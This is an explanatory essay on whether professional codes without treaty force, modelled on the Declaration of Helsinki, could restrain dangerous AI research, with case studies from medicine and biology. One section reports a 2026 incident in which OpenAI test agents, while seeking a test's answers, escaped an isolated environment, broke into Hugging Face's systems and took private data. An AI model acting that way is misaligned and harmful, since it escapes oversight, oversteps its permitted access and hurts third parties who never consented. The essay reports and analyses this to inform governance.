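# Can professional research codes without treaty force restrain dangerous AI development? The evidence from the Declaration of Helsinki

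## The Declaration of Helsinki and why it is compared with rules for AI

The Declaration of Helsinki is a statement of ethical principles for medical research on people. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it eight times, most recently in October 2024. No state has signed it, no court exists to apply it, and the WMA cannot punish researchers who ignore it. Yet ethics committees, research funders and journal publishers all use it (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025, *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*). Legislators have also drawn on it when writing laws on clinical trials.

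That history interests people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies are building AI systems that many researchers consider dangerous, and governments have not agreed on a treaty to limit the work. Medicine is an example of a profession that wrote rules for its own risky research, which other institutions then gave some force.

### From the Nuremberg Code to Helsinki

The Declaration's best-known ancestor, the Nuremberg Code, came out of a criminal trial. On 9 December 1946, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began trying 23 leading German physicians and administrators for the killing of disabled Germans and for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*, several of the doctors argued that their experiments differed little from prewar experiments by German and American scientists.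 They also showed that no international law or informal statement distinguished legal from illegal experiments on human beings.

This defence worried two American doctors working with the prosecution, Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander. In April 1947 Alexander submitted a memorandum that set out six conditions for legitimate research. The judges adopted almost all of it, expanded the six points to ten, and read them into their verdict of 19 August 1947 before they turned to the guilt of each defendant. Those ten points are the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential" and makes each person who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment responsible for checking that consent. Others require that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem and that the subject be free to stop.

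The Code had defects as a rulebook for working doctors. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* describes it as a military code with no standing in civil international law or US law, and points out that its absolute consent rule makes no provision for children or others who cannot consent. Goodyear, Krleza-Jeric and Lemmens (2007), in their *British Medical Journal* editorial *The Declaration of Helsinki*, add that the Code had relatively little effect on practice because it was associated with Nazi crimes.

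The WMA was founded 29 days after the verdict. Physicians from 27 countries held its first General Assembly in Paris on 17 September 1947, according to the World Medical Association's *About us* page, and 115 national medical associations now belong to it and fund it through annual contributions. These members are private associations of physicians, not health ministries. The WMA issues guidance in the form of declarations, resolutions and statements on subjects including torture and tobacco.

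The World Medical Association (WMA) issued its first set of principles for research in 1954. The *British Medical Journal* printed a draft of a fuller code in October 1962, and the WMA adopted the final version, the *Declaration of Helsinki*, about twenty months later, in 1964. The declaration was only 713 words long, and its rules on consent were looser than those of the Nuremberg Code. A doctor who combined research with treatment should obtain the patient's consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". Consent was a firm condition only in research with no therapeutic purpose. The declaration did not require anyone outside the research team to review the plan, and the WMA described its standards as "only a guide to physicians all over the world". Some critics saw the declaration as a retreat from Nuremberg, and its wording gave them some support.

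### What the Declaration asks of researchers

The World Medical Association's current *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) has 37 paragraphs and is almost four times as long as the original. Much of it elaborates on consent, prior review, and the rule that the participant's welfare comes before the interests of science.

Under the current Declaration, a researcher seeking consent must explain the study's aims, methods, risks and expected benefits in plain language, disclose who is funding it and any conflict of interest, and make clear that the person may refuse or withdraw without reprisal. If someone cannot consent, a legal representative decides for them, and the study must either be likely to benefit that person or carry only minimal risk and burden.

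Prior review means that before a study on people begins, the researcher must write a protocol, a document that describes and justifies the whole study, and have it approved by an ethics committee. This committee is an independent panel, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. It must be able to resist pressure from the researcher and the sponsor, and must include at least one member of the general public. It may monitor a study while it runs, suspend it, or withdraw approval. When researchers in one country run a study in another, committees in both must approve it.

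The rule on welfare, the bluntest of the three, is that the purposes of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests" of the individual participant. Researchers may not override those rights and interests even if the trial might help thousands of future patients. The 2024 text explicitly extends this rule to public health emergencies. The remaining paragraphs cover topics such as compensation for injury, limits on placebos, and the duty to publish disappointing results.

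### Sixty years of revisions

The first major revision came in 1975, and *Evolving ethos of medical research* (Liau and Shelat, 2025) links it to scandal. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, American researchers followed 399 Black men with syphilis without telling them their diagnosis, and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. At the Willowbrook state school, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. Both studies continued for eight years after the WMA adopted the Declaration.

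The WMA keeps its superseded texts online, with the word "rescinded" across each page. The main change at each step was as follows.

- June 1964, Helsinki: the WMA adopts the first version, with rules on risk and consent.
- October 1975, Tokyo: the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) introduces committee review and a clause on publication.
- October 1983, Venice: under the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1983), a child who is able to consent must do so, in addition to the guardian.
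- September 1989, Hong Kong: the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1989) specifies a committee independent of both investigator and sponsor.
- October 1996, Somerset West: placebos appear for the first time, in the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1996).
- October 2000, Edinburgh: the WMA rewrites nearly every paragraph and drops the division between therapeutic and non-therapeutic research.
- October 2002, Washington: a note of clarification deals with placebos.
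- October 2004, Tokyo: a second note deals with participants' access to treatment after a trial.
- October 2008, Seoul: the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2008) requires researchers to enter every clinical trial in a public database before they recruit anyone.
- October 2013, Fortaleza: the WMA regroups the text by subject and requires compensation for participants whom research has harmed.
- October 2024, Helsinki: "subjects" become "participants", and the principles extend to everyone involved in medical research.

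Goodyear and colleagues reported complaints in 2007 that the World Medical Association (WMA) revised the Declaration of Helsinki with too little transparency. The 2024 revision took 30 months and was more public. According to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a working group with representatives from 19 countries, led by the American physician Jack Resneck Jr., held eight regional or topical meetings and two rounds of public comment, in which 110 partners took part. The Tel Aviv meeting dealt with big data, machine learning and AI, though the final text does not mention AI.

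One of the larger changes concerned who should follow the Declaration. In 2013 the WMA still addressed it "primarily to physicians" and only encouraged others to adopt it. The WMA now holds that "all individuals, teams, and organizations involved in medical research" should uphold its principles. The working group explained in a commented draft, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), that physicians often lead large teams drawn from many disciplines and that participants deserve the same protection whoever runs the study. The group decided against covering all "health research", partly because that field is so broad.

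### What it means to lack treaty force

The Declaration of Helsinki is not a treaty. The delegates who vote on it represent doctors' associations and cannot commit a government to anything. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1999, which covers some of the same subjects, is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Freyer, Lipprandt and colleagues, in *The WMA Declaration of Helsinki*, call it the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine.

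The WMA writes as if it had more authority than this. Under paragraph 10, no national or international legal requirement should reduce the protections in the Declaration. But if a parliament passes a law that reduces them, the WMA can only object. After the 2008 revision, Eva Bågenholm, who had chaired the drafting group, said that the WMA was looking to governments "to raise their standards to the Declaration's level", as the WMA reported in *WMA reaffirms Primacy of Patients in Medical Research*. Governments were free to turn down this request.

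The text therefore binds nobody until some other body adopts it. A journal can write it into its instructions for authors, a funder into its grant conditions, and a regulator into its rules on evidence. A court can use it as a measure of proper conduct. A professional body can put it into the code that its members must obey. *Normative framework of informed consent in clinical research* reports that the Declaration is binding in Germany, Poland and Russia because their medical codes of ethics include it. The Declaration binds German doctors even though it has no treaty force, while the Oviedo Convention does not bind Germany, which has not ratified that treaty.

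A body that adopts the Declaration can also choose what to take from it. The European Union's clinical trials directive of April 2001 cited the 1996 version, although the WMA had replaced it six months earlier. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* reproduces the passage. The regulation that now governs European trials, in effect since January 2022, again refers to the Declaration's ethical principles.

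The same dependence limits the effect of the WMA's 2024 decision to address researchers who are not physicians. Professional law in Germany obliges physicians to take their research to an ethics committee, but Freyer and colleagues point out that no professional law covers all other researchers. For a statistician or a software developer on a medical study, the wider wording creates a moral duty but doesn't change their legal position, unless an employer or a learned society requires them to follow the Declaration. The ethical guidelines of Germany's learned society for medical informatics, biometry and epidemiology already require every member to be familiar with the Declaration and follow it.

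The extent of the Declaration's influence is disputed. Goodyear and colleagues thought it had considerable moral authority but only limited direct legal authority, and called it "more symbolic than instrumental". They also thought its effectiveness was hard to estimate because nobody monitors compliance.

### Four routes to an effect

The Declaration's force comes mostly from gatekeepers, which are bodies such as journals, funders and regulators that can refuse researchers something they need. The WMA sets the standard but controls none of these bodies, and they decide whether to refuse people who fall short of it.

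Since 1975, the Declaration has included a clause under which editors should not accept reports of research that breaks its principles. This gives researchers a reason to comply, because their careers depend on published papers. Many journals now require compliance before they publish a paper, but editors see the paper only after the study is over.

A funder can withhold a grant, and an ethics committee can refuse permission, before anyone has enrolled in a study. The 1975 Declaration gave the committee only an advisory role, described as "consideration, comment and guidance". The 2008 version requires the committee's approval before a study begins.

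Market access matters mainly to companies. A firm cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence from its trials, and a regulator can reject evidence from trials it considers unethical. *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, a study of how people interpret and apply the Declaration's placebo rules, found that regulators seem to consider several ethical guidelines, along with local law, when they make decisions about drugs.

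The last route is through the profession itself, by discipline and conscience. Where a medical code incorporates the Declaration, a doctor who violates it may have to answer to the body that enforces the code and, in the worst case, may lose the right to practise. A doctor who believes in the principles will also turn down a study that violates them, without anyone else having to block it. Goodyear and colleagues were wary of relying on conscience because they saw the Declaration as a morality imposed from outside. They warned that its principles would "remain simply words" unless researchers made them their own.

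### Why writers on AI look to medicine

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Writers who propose medicine as a model for governing frontier AI point to similarities between the two fields. In medicine in 1964, as in AI now, specialists understood the hazards of their research better than legislators did, and many of the people exposed to those hazards had no part in running it. Medical research also crossed borders, and doctors wrote down limits on researchers' conduct without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty. The Declaration appeals to these writers because it began with no power behind it and gained some as successive institutions put it to use. Proposals differ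 on what AI should borrow from medicine. Some call for a common code of conduct, some for independent committees that would review dangerous experiments in advance, and some for licences that an engineer could lose.

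## What a code for AI research would have to forbid

A common code, a review committee and a licensing body would all first need a statement of what AI researchers may not do. The Declaration of Helsinki offers limited help in writing one. The World Medical Association's current text covers research on human participants, including research on identifiable human material or data. Researchers can name or trace these people, and so can ask for their consent.

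The harms people fear from frontier AI would mostly fall on those who never enrolled in a study. An AI system might attack a hospital's computers or help a stranger make a weapon. A developer could not ask everyone at risk for consent, and none of them could withdraw.

The Declaration also deals mostly with how researchers should conduct a study. If an ethics committee rejects a doctor's plan, the doctor can usually come back with a lower dose or a clearer consent form. Some critics of frontier AI think certain work is too dangerous under any plan now available. A code based on their view would sometimes have to require researchers to stop, and the closest precedents for that come from biology.

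### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs. To measure the models' full ability, it had left out some of the protections in its public products.

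The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test when they reached the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. According to an earlier notice from OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other outside services.

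The damage was minor compared with what people fear from AI, but the victims had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". A medical ethics committee reviewing the plan in advance would have found no human participants in it.

Outsiders also had little chance of foreseeing the danger. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several signals and failed to act on them. The model mainly responsible was a research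 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the public learned of it because the experiment went wrong on another company's computers.

### Which acts a code might cover

**Training a more capable model.** Nobody can measure exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so a code would have to limit something developers know in advance, such as the amount of computation they plan to use. Such a limit could miss gains in capability. OpenAI described its July prototype as comparable in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but even more capable, so a limit on scale that allowed Sol would probably have allowed the prototype too. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they can't easily tell whether its machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI began training several unreleased research models in May and June 2026 and described those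 runs publicly only in August.

A rule against running a new model inside the company at all would be clear, but it would also forbid the tests that show whether the model is dangerous. The code would therefore have to distinguish testing a model from using it for other work, for example by allowing staff to examine it but not to give it access to the company's other systems. Employees could see a violation, but people outside would normally depend on a leak, an audit or the company's own account. A rule that took effect only at public release would not cover internal use.

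**Letting AI automate AI research** is probably the hardest act to define. A programmer who accepts one suggested line of code is using AI in AI research, and so is a manager who lets a thousand agents choose, run and interpret experiments, with no obvious cutoff between them. A professional code could set a narrower rule that forbids agents to start a training run without a person's approval, but a busy person may approve requests without checking them. The only outward sign of a violation might be a company's unusually fast progress, which could have other causes.

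A code could list hazardous tests fairly precisely, such as tests of a model's skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons, with its usual safeguards reduced. Banning these tests outright would leave developers unaware of what their models can do. The Declaration's method of prior review would work better than a ban, because a committee could demand a written plan and check the isolation before a test starts. Since the incident, OpenAI has tightened isolation and internet access, quarantined the prototype's weights and delayed some training runs. It took these steps after the harm, and an outside committee could have required them earlier only if it had known about the test beforehand.

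**Releasing weights.** A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Publishing them is a definite act that everyone can see. A code would still need a standard for which models are too dangerous to publish. It would also have to work before publication, since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

Even when an accident is visible, finding its cause takes an investigation. According to The Decoder's report on recommendations from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an outside investigator would want to know, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Only the developer holds most of that evidence, so an investigator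 needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the evidence.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

Biologists once agreed to stop a line of research before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The bacterium they used most, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. At a conference in 1973, scientists worried about this asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

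The biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The group's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatories. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was making bacterial plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves, which could give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

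The letter was narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that people often remember. It recommended only careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some scientifically worthwhile work. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the following year.

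Many scientists protested against the appeal, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. No inspectors visited laboratories, so "universally observed" can mean only that no breach came to light. Time's *Doomsday* found a partial precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany but did not try to stop the experiments.

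The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, among them lawyers as well as scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow. The Scientist described the meeting 25 years later as contentious and gruelling. It produced guidelines that let most of the work resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines of its own and made them a condition of its grants. A university laboratory that ignored them now risked its grants as well as its reputation. Private companies could comply voluntarily, but the NIH could not compel them to.

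The request held for seven months without any penalty, and the letter itself suggests some of the reasons. A biologist could tell from its two descriptions whether a planned experiment was on the list. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to develop the technique, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments were giving them up themselves. They were asking for a delay until a proposed meeting, which is much easier to accept than a permanent ban. The academic reward system probably helped too, because a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

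Frontier AI has few of these advantages. A company can profit from a model without publishing how it trained it, and it may lose customers with every month of delay. The number of companies is small, which ought to make an agreement easier, but each has more to gain from breaking it than a university biologist had in 1974. The moratorium is good evidence that researchers can stop for a short time because of a plausible worry, but much weaker evidence that profitable work could be halted for long.

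### The call not to build mirror life

A more recent appeal from biologists, concerning mirror bacteria, has no planned end. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but living things almost always use only one. Natural amino acids are nearly all left-handed, for example. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria evolved to recognise natural molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals, crops and the wild.

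In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) urged scientists not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China and the United States, and one of them, Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards making mirror cells (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). The appeal extended to organisms with built-in safety features. Think Global Health explains that once someone can build a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories, a person with moderate training could remove that dependence. Openly released AI weights raise a similar difficulty, because anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards away.

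No one has built a mirror organism. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still described such organisms as hypothetical, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) put the ability to make one at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no group was known to be working on one, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

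The appeal has gained support but has not yet led to a worldwide ban. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while the British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group to recommend where governments and scientific bodies should set limits.

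The firmest step so far is again a funding rule. On 20 July 2026, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that would create mirror organisms. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must also report dangerous work that other funders pay for, but the policy does not forbid privately funded laboratories to do mirror-organism research. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new statute. Purely computational design also remains permitted in most cases.

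Even scientists who accept the danger of mirror life disagree about where research should stop. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image copy of the machine that builds proteins in every cell. Some researchers want it as a tool for making drugs, while others consider it too close to a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and has warned about mirror life, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not sit "just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then be enough for disaster. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger, arguing that animals have mounted strong immune responses to some mirror molecules and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria.

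Mirror life is an unusually easy case for restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to offer little that chemists could not produce by safer means. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case in both respects. Companies already have the models and sell access to them, and governments want them for military and economic reasons. Biologists' success in discouraging mirror life would therefore be weak evidence that AI developers could abandon their next model. Oehm's advice to draw the line early still seems to apply to both.

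### Four tests for any mechanism

Whether a journal, a funder or a licensing body could enforce a prohibition on AI research depends on four questions.

1. **Does the rule define the forbidden act?** Researchers need to know before they begin whether their plan breaks it. The 1974 letter described two types of experiment in terms a working biologist could apply. "Dangerous AI research" gives an engineer no such guidance.

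2. **Can anyone outside see the act?** The enforcer must learn of it in time to intervene. Publishing a model's weights is visible but hard to undo, while training and internal use can go on for months unseen.

3. **Does the researcher need what the gatekeeper holds?** American university biologists needed NIH grants, and the threat of losing one mattered to them. A company that pays for its own research may be indifferent to a funder's rules, unless it also wants a government contract or something else the funder controls.

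4. **Can the researcher go elsewhere?** A refusal achieves little if another journal, investor or country will accept the work. The same applies if the researcher complies and a competitor does the work instead. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, so a halt at OpenAI alone would not keep those abilities out of the world for long.

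## How medical journals enforce the Declaration

Journals have had a part in enforcing the Declaration of Helsinki since 1975, when the World Medical Association added a clause on publication. Each journal decides whether and how to apply the clause.

### The publication clause

The clause is one sentence in the eighth of the twelve basic principles in the World Medical Association's 1975 text. That principle requires doctors to report their results accurately, and the clause adds that reports of experiments that do not follow the Declaration "should not be accepted for publication".

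Angelski, Fernandez and colleagues (2012), in *The publication of ethically uncertain research*, date the clause to 1964, apparently by mistake. The World Medical Association's 1964 text does not mention publication, and the words they quote, about the "ethical obligations" of authors and publishers, are not in the 1975 text either. They cite a copy printed in 2004, so they may have taken a later revision's wording for the original. The date matters because it means that for its first eleven years the Declaration gave no outsider, whether editor or committee, any part in enforcing it.

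Two organisations of editors have turned the clause into working rules, which *Do Editorial Policies Support Ethical Research?* (Strech, Metz and Knüppel, 2014) describes. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose requirements many journals follow, wants journals to include the requirement for informed consent in their instructions to authors and to state in the published article that the researchers obtained it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises its member editors, wants them to make sure that reports of clinical trials cite compliance with the Declaration.

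An author states in a sentence or two of the paper that an ethics committee approved the study and that the participants consented. An editor who finds no such statement can ask for one, demand a copy of the committee's approval letter, or reject the paper. Some editors also write to the author's employer.

Authors comply with journals' ethics requirements because they have more to lose than the journal does if a paper is rejected. In *Ethics and Editors*, Brackbill and Hellegers called publication "the sole route to professional success" for scientists, since salaries, tenure and promotion all depended on it. Drug companies also have a commercial reason to comply, because a trial in a respected journal helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug, and advertising is a poor substitute.

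The pressure to publish gives doctors a reason to obtain ethics approval, but also a reason to claim it falsely. In Sami's *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, co-founder of a website that tracks withdrawn papers, blames career incentives for the trade in fabricated research.

### Should editors refuse unethical research?

By the time an editor reads a paper on a study that breached the Declaration, the participants have already been exposed to the risk. Refusing to publish the paper can't help them and can only discourage other researchers from doing the same. Doctors have disagreed about whether that justifies refusal.

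Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who exposed a series of unethical studies in the 1960s, compared publishing such work to admitting unconstitutionally obtained evidence in court. Jay Katz, a physician who taught law at Yale, replied that the public could not judge research it never saw. Brackbill and Hellegers recount that Katz's supporters most often cited the Willowbrook hepatitis experiments. Journals published the results, and some ran admiring editorials, but editors reconsidered after outraged readers wrote in. If editors had rejected the papers, fewer people would have known there was anything to object to.

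Angelski and colleagues report two more arguments for Katz's position. Rejecting a paper may waste data that participants took risks to provide, and another team may then expose new participants to the same risks to collect that data again.

Katz's argument works only if papers describe how researchers treated their subjects, and many did not. Brackbill and Hellegers found a 1977 article in which researchers had given infectious hepatitis material to federal prison inmates who, in the paper's word, "volunteered". In another, volunteers swallowed a filtrate of diarrhoeal stool, and more than half fell ill. Neither paper mentioned informed consent. Journals were short of space and pressed authors to be brief, so readers usually had too little information to judge a study's ethics.

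### What editors say they do

In 1966, according to Brackbill and Hellegers, a survey by the law and medicine institute at Boston University found that most medical editors did not think it was their responsibility to check whether authors had protected their subjects. Four years later, the Council of Biology Editors recommended that journals conduct an ethical review and ask for proof of approval by an institutional review board (IRB).

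In December 1977, Brackbill and Hellegers sent a five-question survey to the editors of 138 core medical journals to find out how widely editors had adopted that advice, and 75 completed it. Of these, 58 (77%) agreed that editors should refuse research with clear ethical violations. Yet only 23 of the 58 told reviewers to look for violations, and only nine required authors to send proof of approval. One editor complained that "the ethical witch hunt has gone too far". Sixty-seven of the 75 planned no change in policy.

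The survey also compared the editors' policies with what their journals printed, using 1,575 articles on human subjects from 1977. In journals whose instructions asked for informed consent, 35% of articles mentioned it, compared with 18% in other journals. The share was 39% where the editor required proof of IRB approval and 23% elsewhere. Journals with these requirements may have attracted more careful authors, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference. Even in the journals that asked for consent, most of the articles the editors published did not mention it.

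Thirty years later, Angelski and colleagues surveyed the editors-in-chief of 103 English-language journals about their practice. They emailed the survey in late 2007, followed up for a year, and received 34 replies. Twenty-nine editors (85%) said they would always reject ethically uncertain research on ethical grounds alone. Only 13 (38%) told their reviewers to recommend rejection on those grounds, although 24 asked reviewers to consider whether a manuscript followed ethical guidelines.

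Six of the editors (18%) admitted having published suspect work themselves, according to the abstract, though the results section gives the number as five (15%). The abstract refers to the past ten years and the results section to the editor's time in the post, which might explain the difference, but the paper does not address it. Two-thirds of the editors did not answer, and those with lax policies had the least reason to, so the true share could well be higher.

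Twenty-nine of the 34 editors had come across ethically uncertain research at least once in the previous five years. Twenty-one had reported a case to the author's institution at some point, but only five had ever told a funder. When an editor rejects a paper and tells nobody, the author can send it to another journal.

It is also unclear how much of this concerned the treatment of participants. When Angelski and colleagues asked for an example of unethical research, most editors who gave one described plagiarism or publishing the same results twice. While 88% of editors would have notified an institution or funder about fraudulent data, only 50% would have done so about missing committee approval or missing consent. Editors may have taken plagiarism and fraud more seriously because they directly damage the journal and its readers.

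Instructions to authors are better evidence than editors' opinions because they are public and studying them doesn't depend on survey replies. In 2012, Strech and colleagues read the instructions of all 123 eligible psychiatry journals. They later started fake submissions to see what the journals' websites asked for.

- 54% recommended or required ethics review.
- 37% referred to the Declaration of Helsinki.
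- 14% required authors to report the approval in the paper.
- 6% asked for the committee's documents.

The ten most cited journals did about as well as the others on ethics review, and only two of them referred to the Declaration. No journal asked authors to justify a design with particular risks, such as taking patients off their usual medicines. Some psychiatric patients can't give valid consent, so one might have expected psychiatry journals to be stricter than most.

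### The rise in reported approval

Whatever the instructions required, authors gradually began to report ethics approval. Jokstad (2017), in *Cochrane Collaboration Systematic Reviews may be based on trials not approved*, traced the change in dentistry. The Cochrane Collaboration is an international network that pools the results of medical trials, and clinicians and health authorities rely heavily on its reviews. Jokstad looked up the 960 trials behind 95 of its reviews on dental and oral health. Jokstad did not read 272 of them, mostly because they were behind a paywall, not online or not in English. For the other 688, Jokstad recorded whether the paper mentioned approval by an ethics committee. Merely stating that the researchers had followed the Declaration did not count.

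| Period of publication | Trials read | Trials reporting approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1985 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| 1990–94 | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| 1995–99 | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| 2000–04 | 104 | 60 | 58% |
| 2005–09 | 218 | 174 | 80% |
| 2010 onwards | 253 | 215 | 85% |

These shares leave out the unread papers, but Jokstad's own percentages include them in the total, which makes reporting look rarer than it was, especially in the early years. The early figures are still uncertain, because 24 of the 38 trials from 1985–89 were not read. The first paper in the collection to report approval was a 1989 study of an electric toothbrush, fourteen years after the WMA introduced both committee review and the publication clause.

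The count can't separate the influence of journals from that of the law. A 1974 US statute required ethics review, and funders and hospitals elsewhere introduced their own rules, so later authors had more approvals to report. Journals probably had more influence on the level of detail. Before 2000, none of the papers gave an approval number or date that an outsider could trace. Since 2010, 57 of the 253 have done so, less than a quarter.

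Rates in other fields vary widely. *The silence of the labs* (Badia, Llambrich and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen earlier studies of how often papers fail to report ethics approval. In five major general medical journals, 31% of trials published before 1997 didn't report it, compared with 18% of later ones. In another group of five major journals, only 3.2% of articles from 2005–06 left it out. Among 9,488 trials published in the core Chinese nursing journals between 2013 and 2016, the figure was 74.1%, compared with 6.3% in leading international nursing journals of about the same period. The studies used different definitions, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a researcher without approval could avoid the strict journals and publish in less prestigious ones.

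### Why reported approval is not ethical conduct

A missing statement does not prove that a study lacked approval. As Jokstad points out, the researchers may have had approval and forgotten to mention it, and the reviewers and editor may have missed the omission. A survey of children's medicine that Strech and colleagues cite found that only 52% of articles reported approval, but just one in seven of the studies had gone without review. Many of the studies whose articles did not mention approval had therefore been reviewed. Some of the rise in Jokstad's figures must likewise come from authors who had always sought approval and had begun to report it.

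The opposite mistake is more serious, because a paper can report approval and still describe research that wronged people. Ethics committees approve plans, but Brackbill and Hellegers noted that they did not watch how researchers carried out those plans and had no means of detecting departures from them. A doctor who skips the consent conversation therefore has the same approval letter as one who takes time over it.

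An ethics approval letter may not support a paper's claim of prior approval. *Retraction* (2019), a notice in *PLOS ONE*, describes one example, a Chinese study of patients with hepatitis C who had received liver transplants. When the journal asked for the approval document, the researchers sent one dated after they had started recruiting. The journal had already published the paper, and discovered the date only because outsiders had raised a different concern about where the livers came from.

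According to Jokstad, COPE tells editors to "seek assurances" that an appropriate body has approved the research. This rule reflects how little most journals can check. The assurances come from the author, who has the most to lose by admitting that the research wasn't approved. Counts of published statements also don't show whether doctors treated participants any better as the statements became more common.

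### Trial registration

In 2005 the ICMJE began requiring anyone who wanted to publish a clinical trial in its members' journals to enter the trial in a public database before enrolling the first patient.

The problem was selective publication. A company that ran several trials of a drug could publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest, and researchers could change a trial's question after seeing the data. Editors could not detect either practice from a manuscript. A public entry made in advance would at least show that the trial existed and what its organisers had planned to measure.

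The ICMJE sets policy for only a few journals (twelve at the time), but they included some of the most prestigious in medicine, and many others copied the rule. The committee reviewed the results two years later in *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007). Researchers and sponsors had objected strongly at first, fearing that registration would be a burden and stifle competition, but they complied. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American government database that was then the largest of its kind, held 13,153 trials in May 2005, before the policy took effect. By October it held 22,714, an increase of 73%, and by April 2007 more than 40,000.

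Part of the first surge was probably a backlog, since the database gained well over 400 trials a week in those months of 2005 but only a little over 200 a week by April 2007. Still, thousands of trials appeared just as the journals' deadline arrived, and the deadline seems the most likely cause. No law changed that summer, and ClinicalTrials.gov had been open to the public for five years. This is the best evidence that journals can change what researchers do before a study begins.

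Registration left two problems unsolved, one of which was the quality of the entries. A sponsor could technically comply while describing the drug or the main outcome so vaguely that a reader learned almost nothing. Laine and colleagues repeated that an entry with missing or uninformative fields did not count as registration, but an editor had to read the entry to know whether it qualified.

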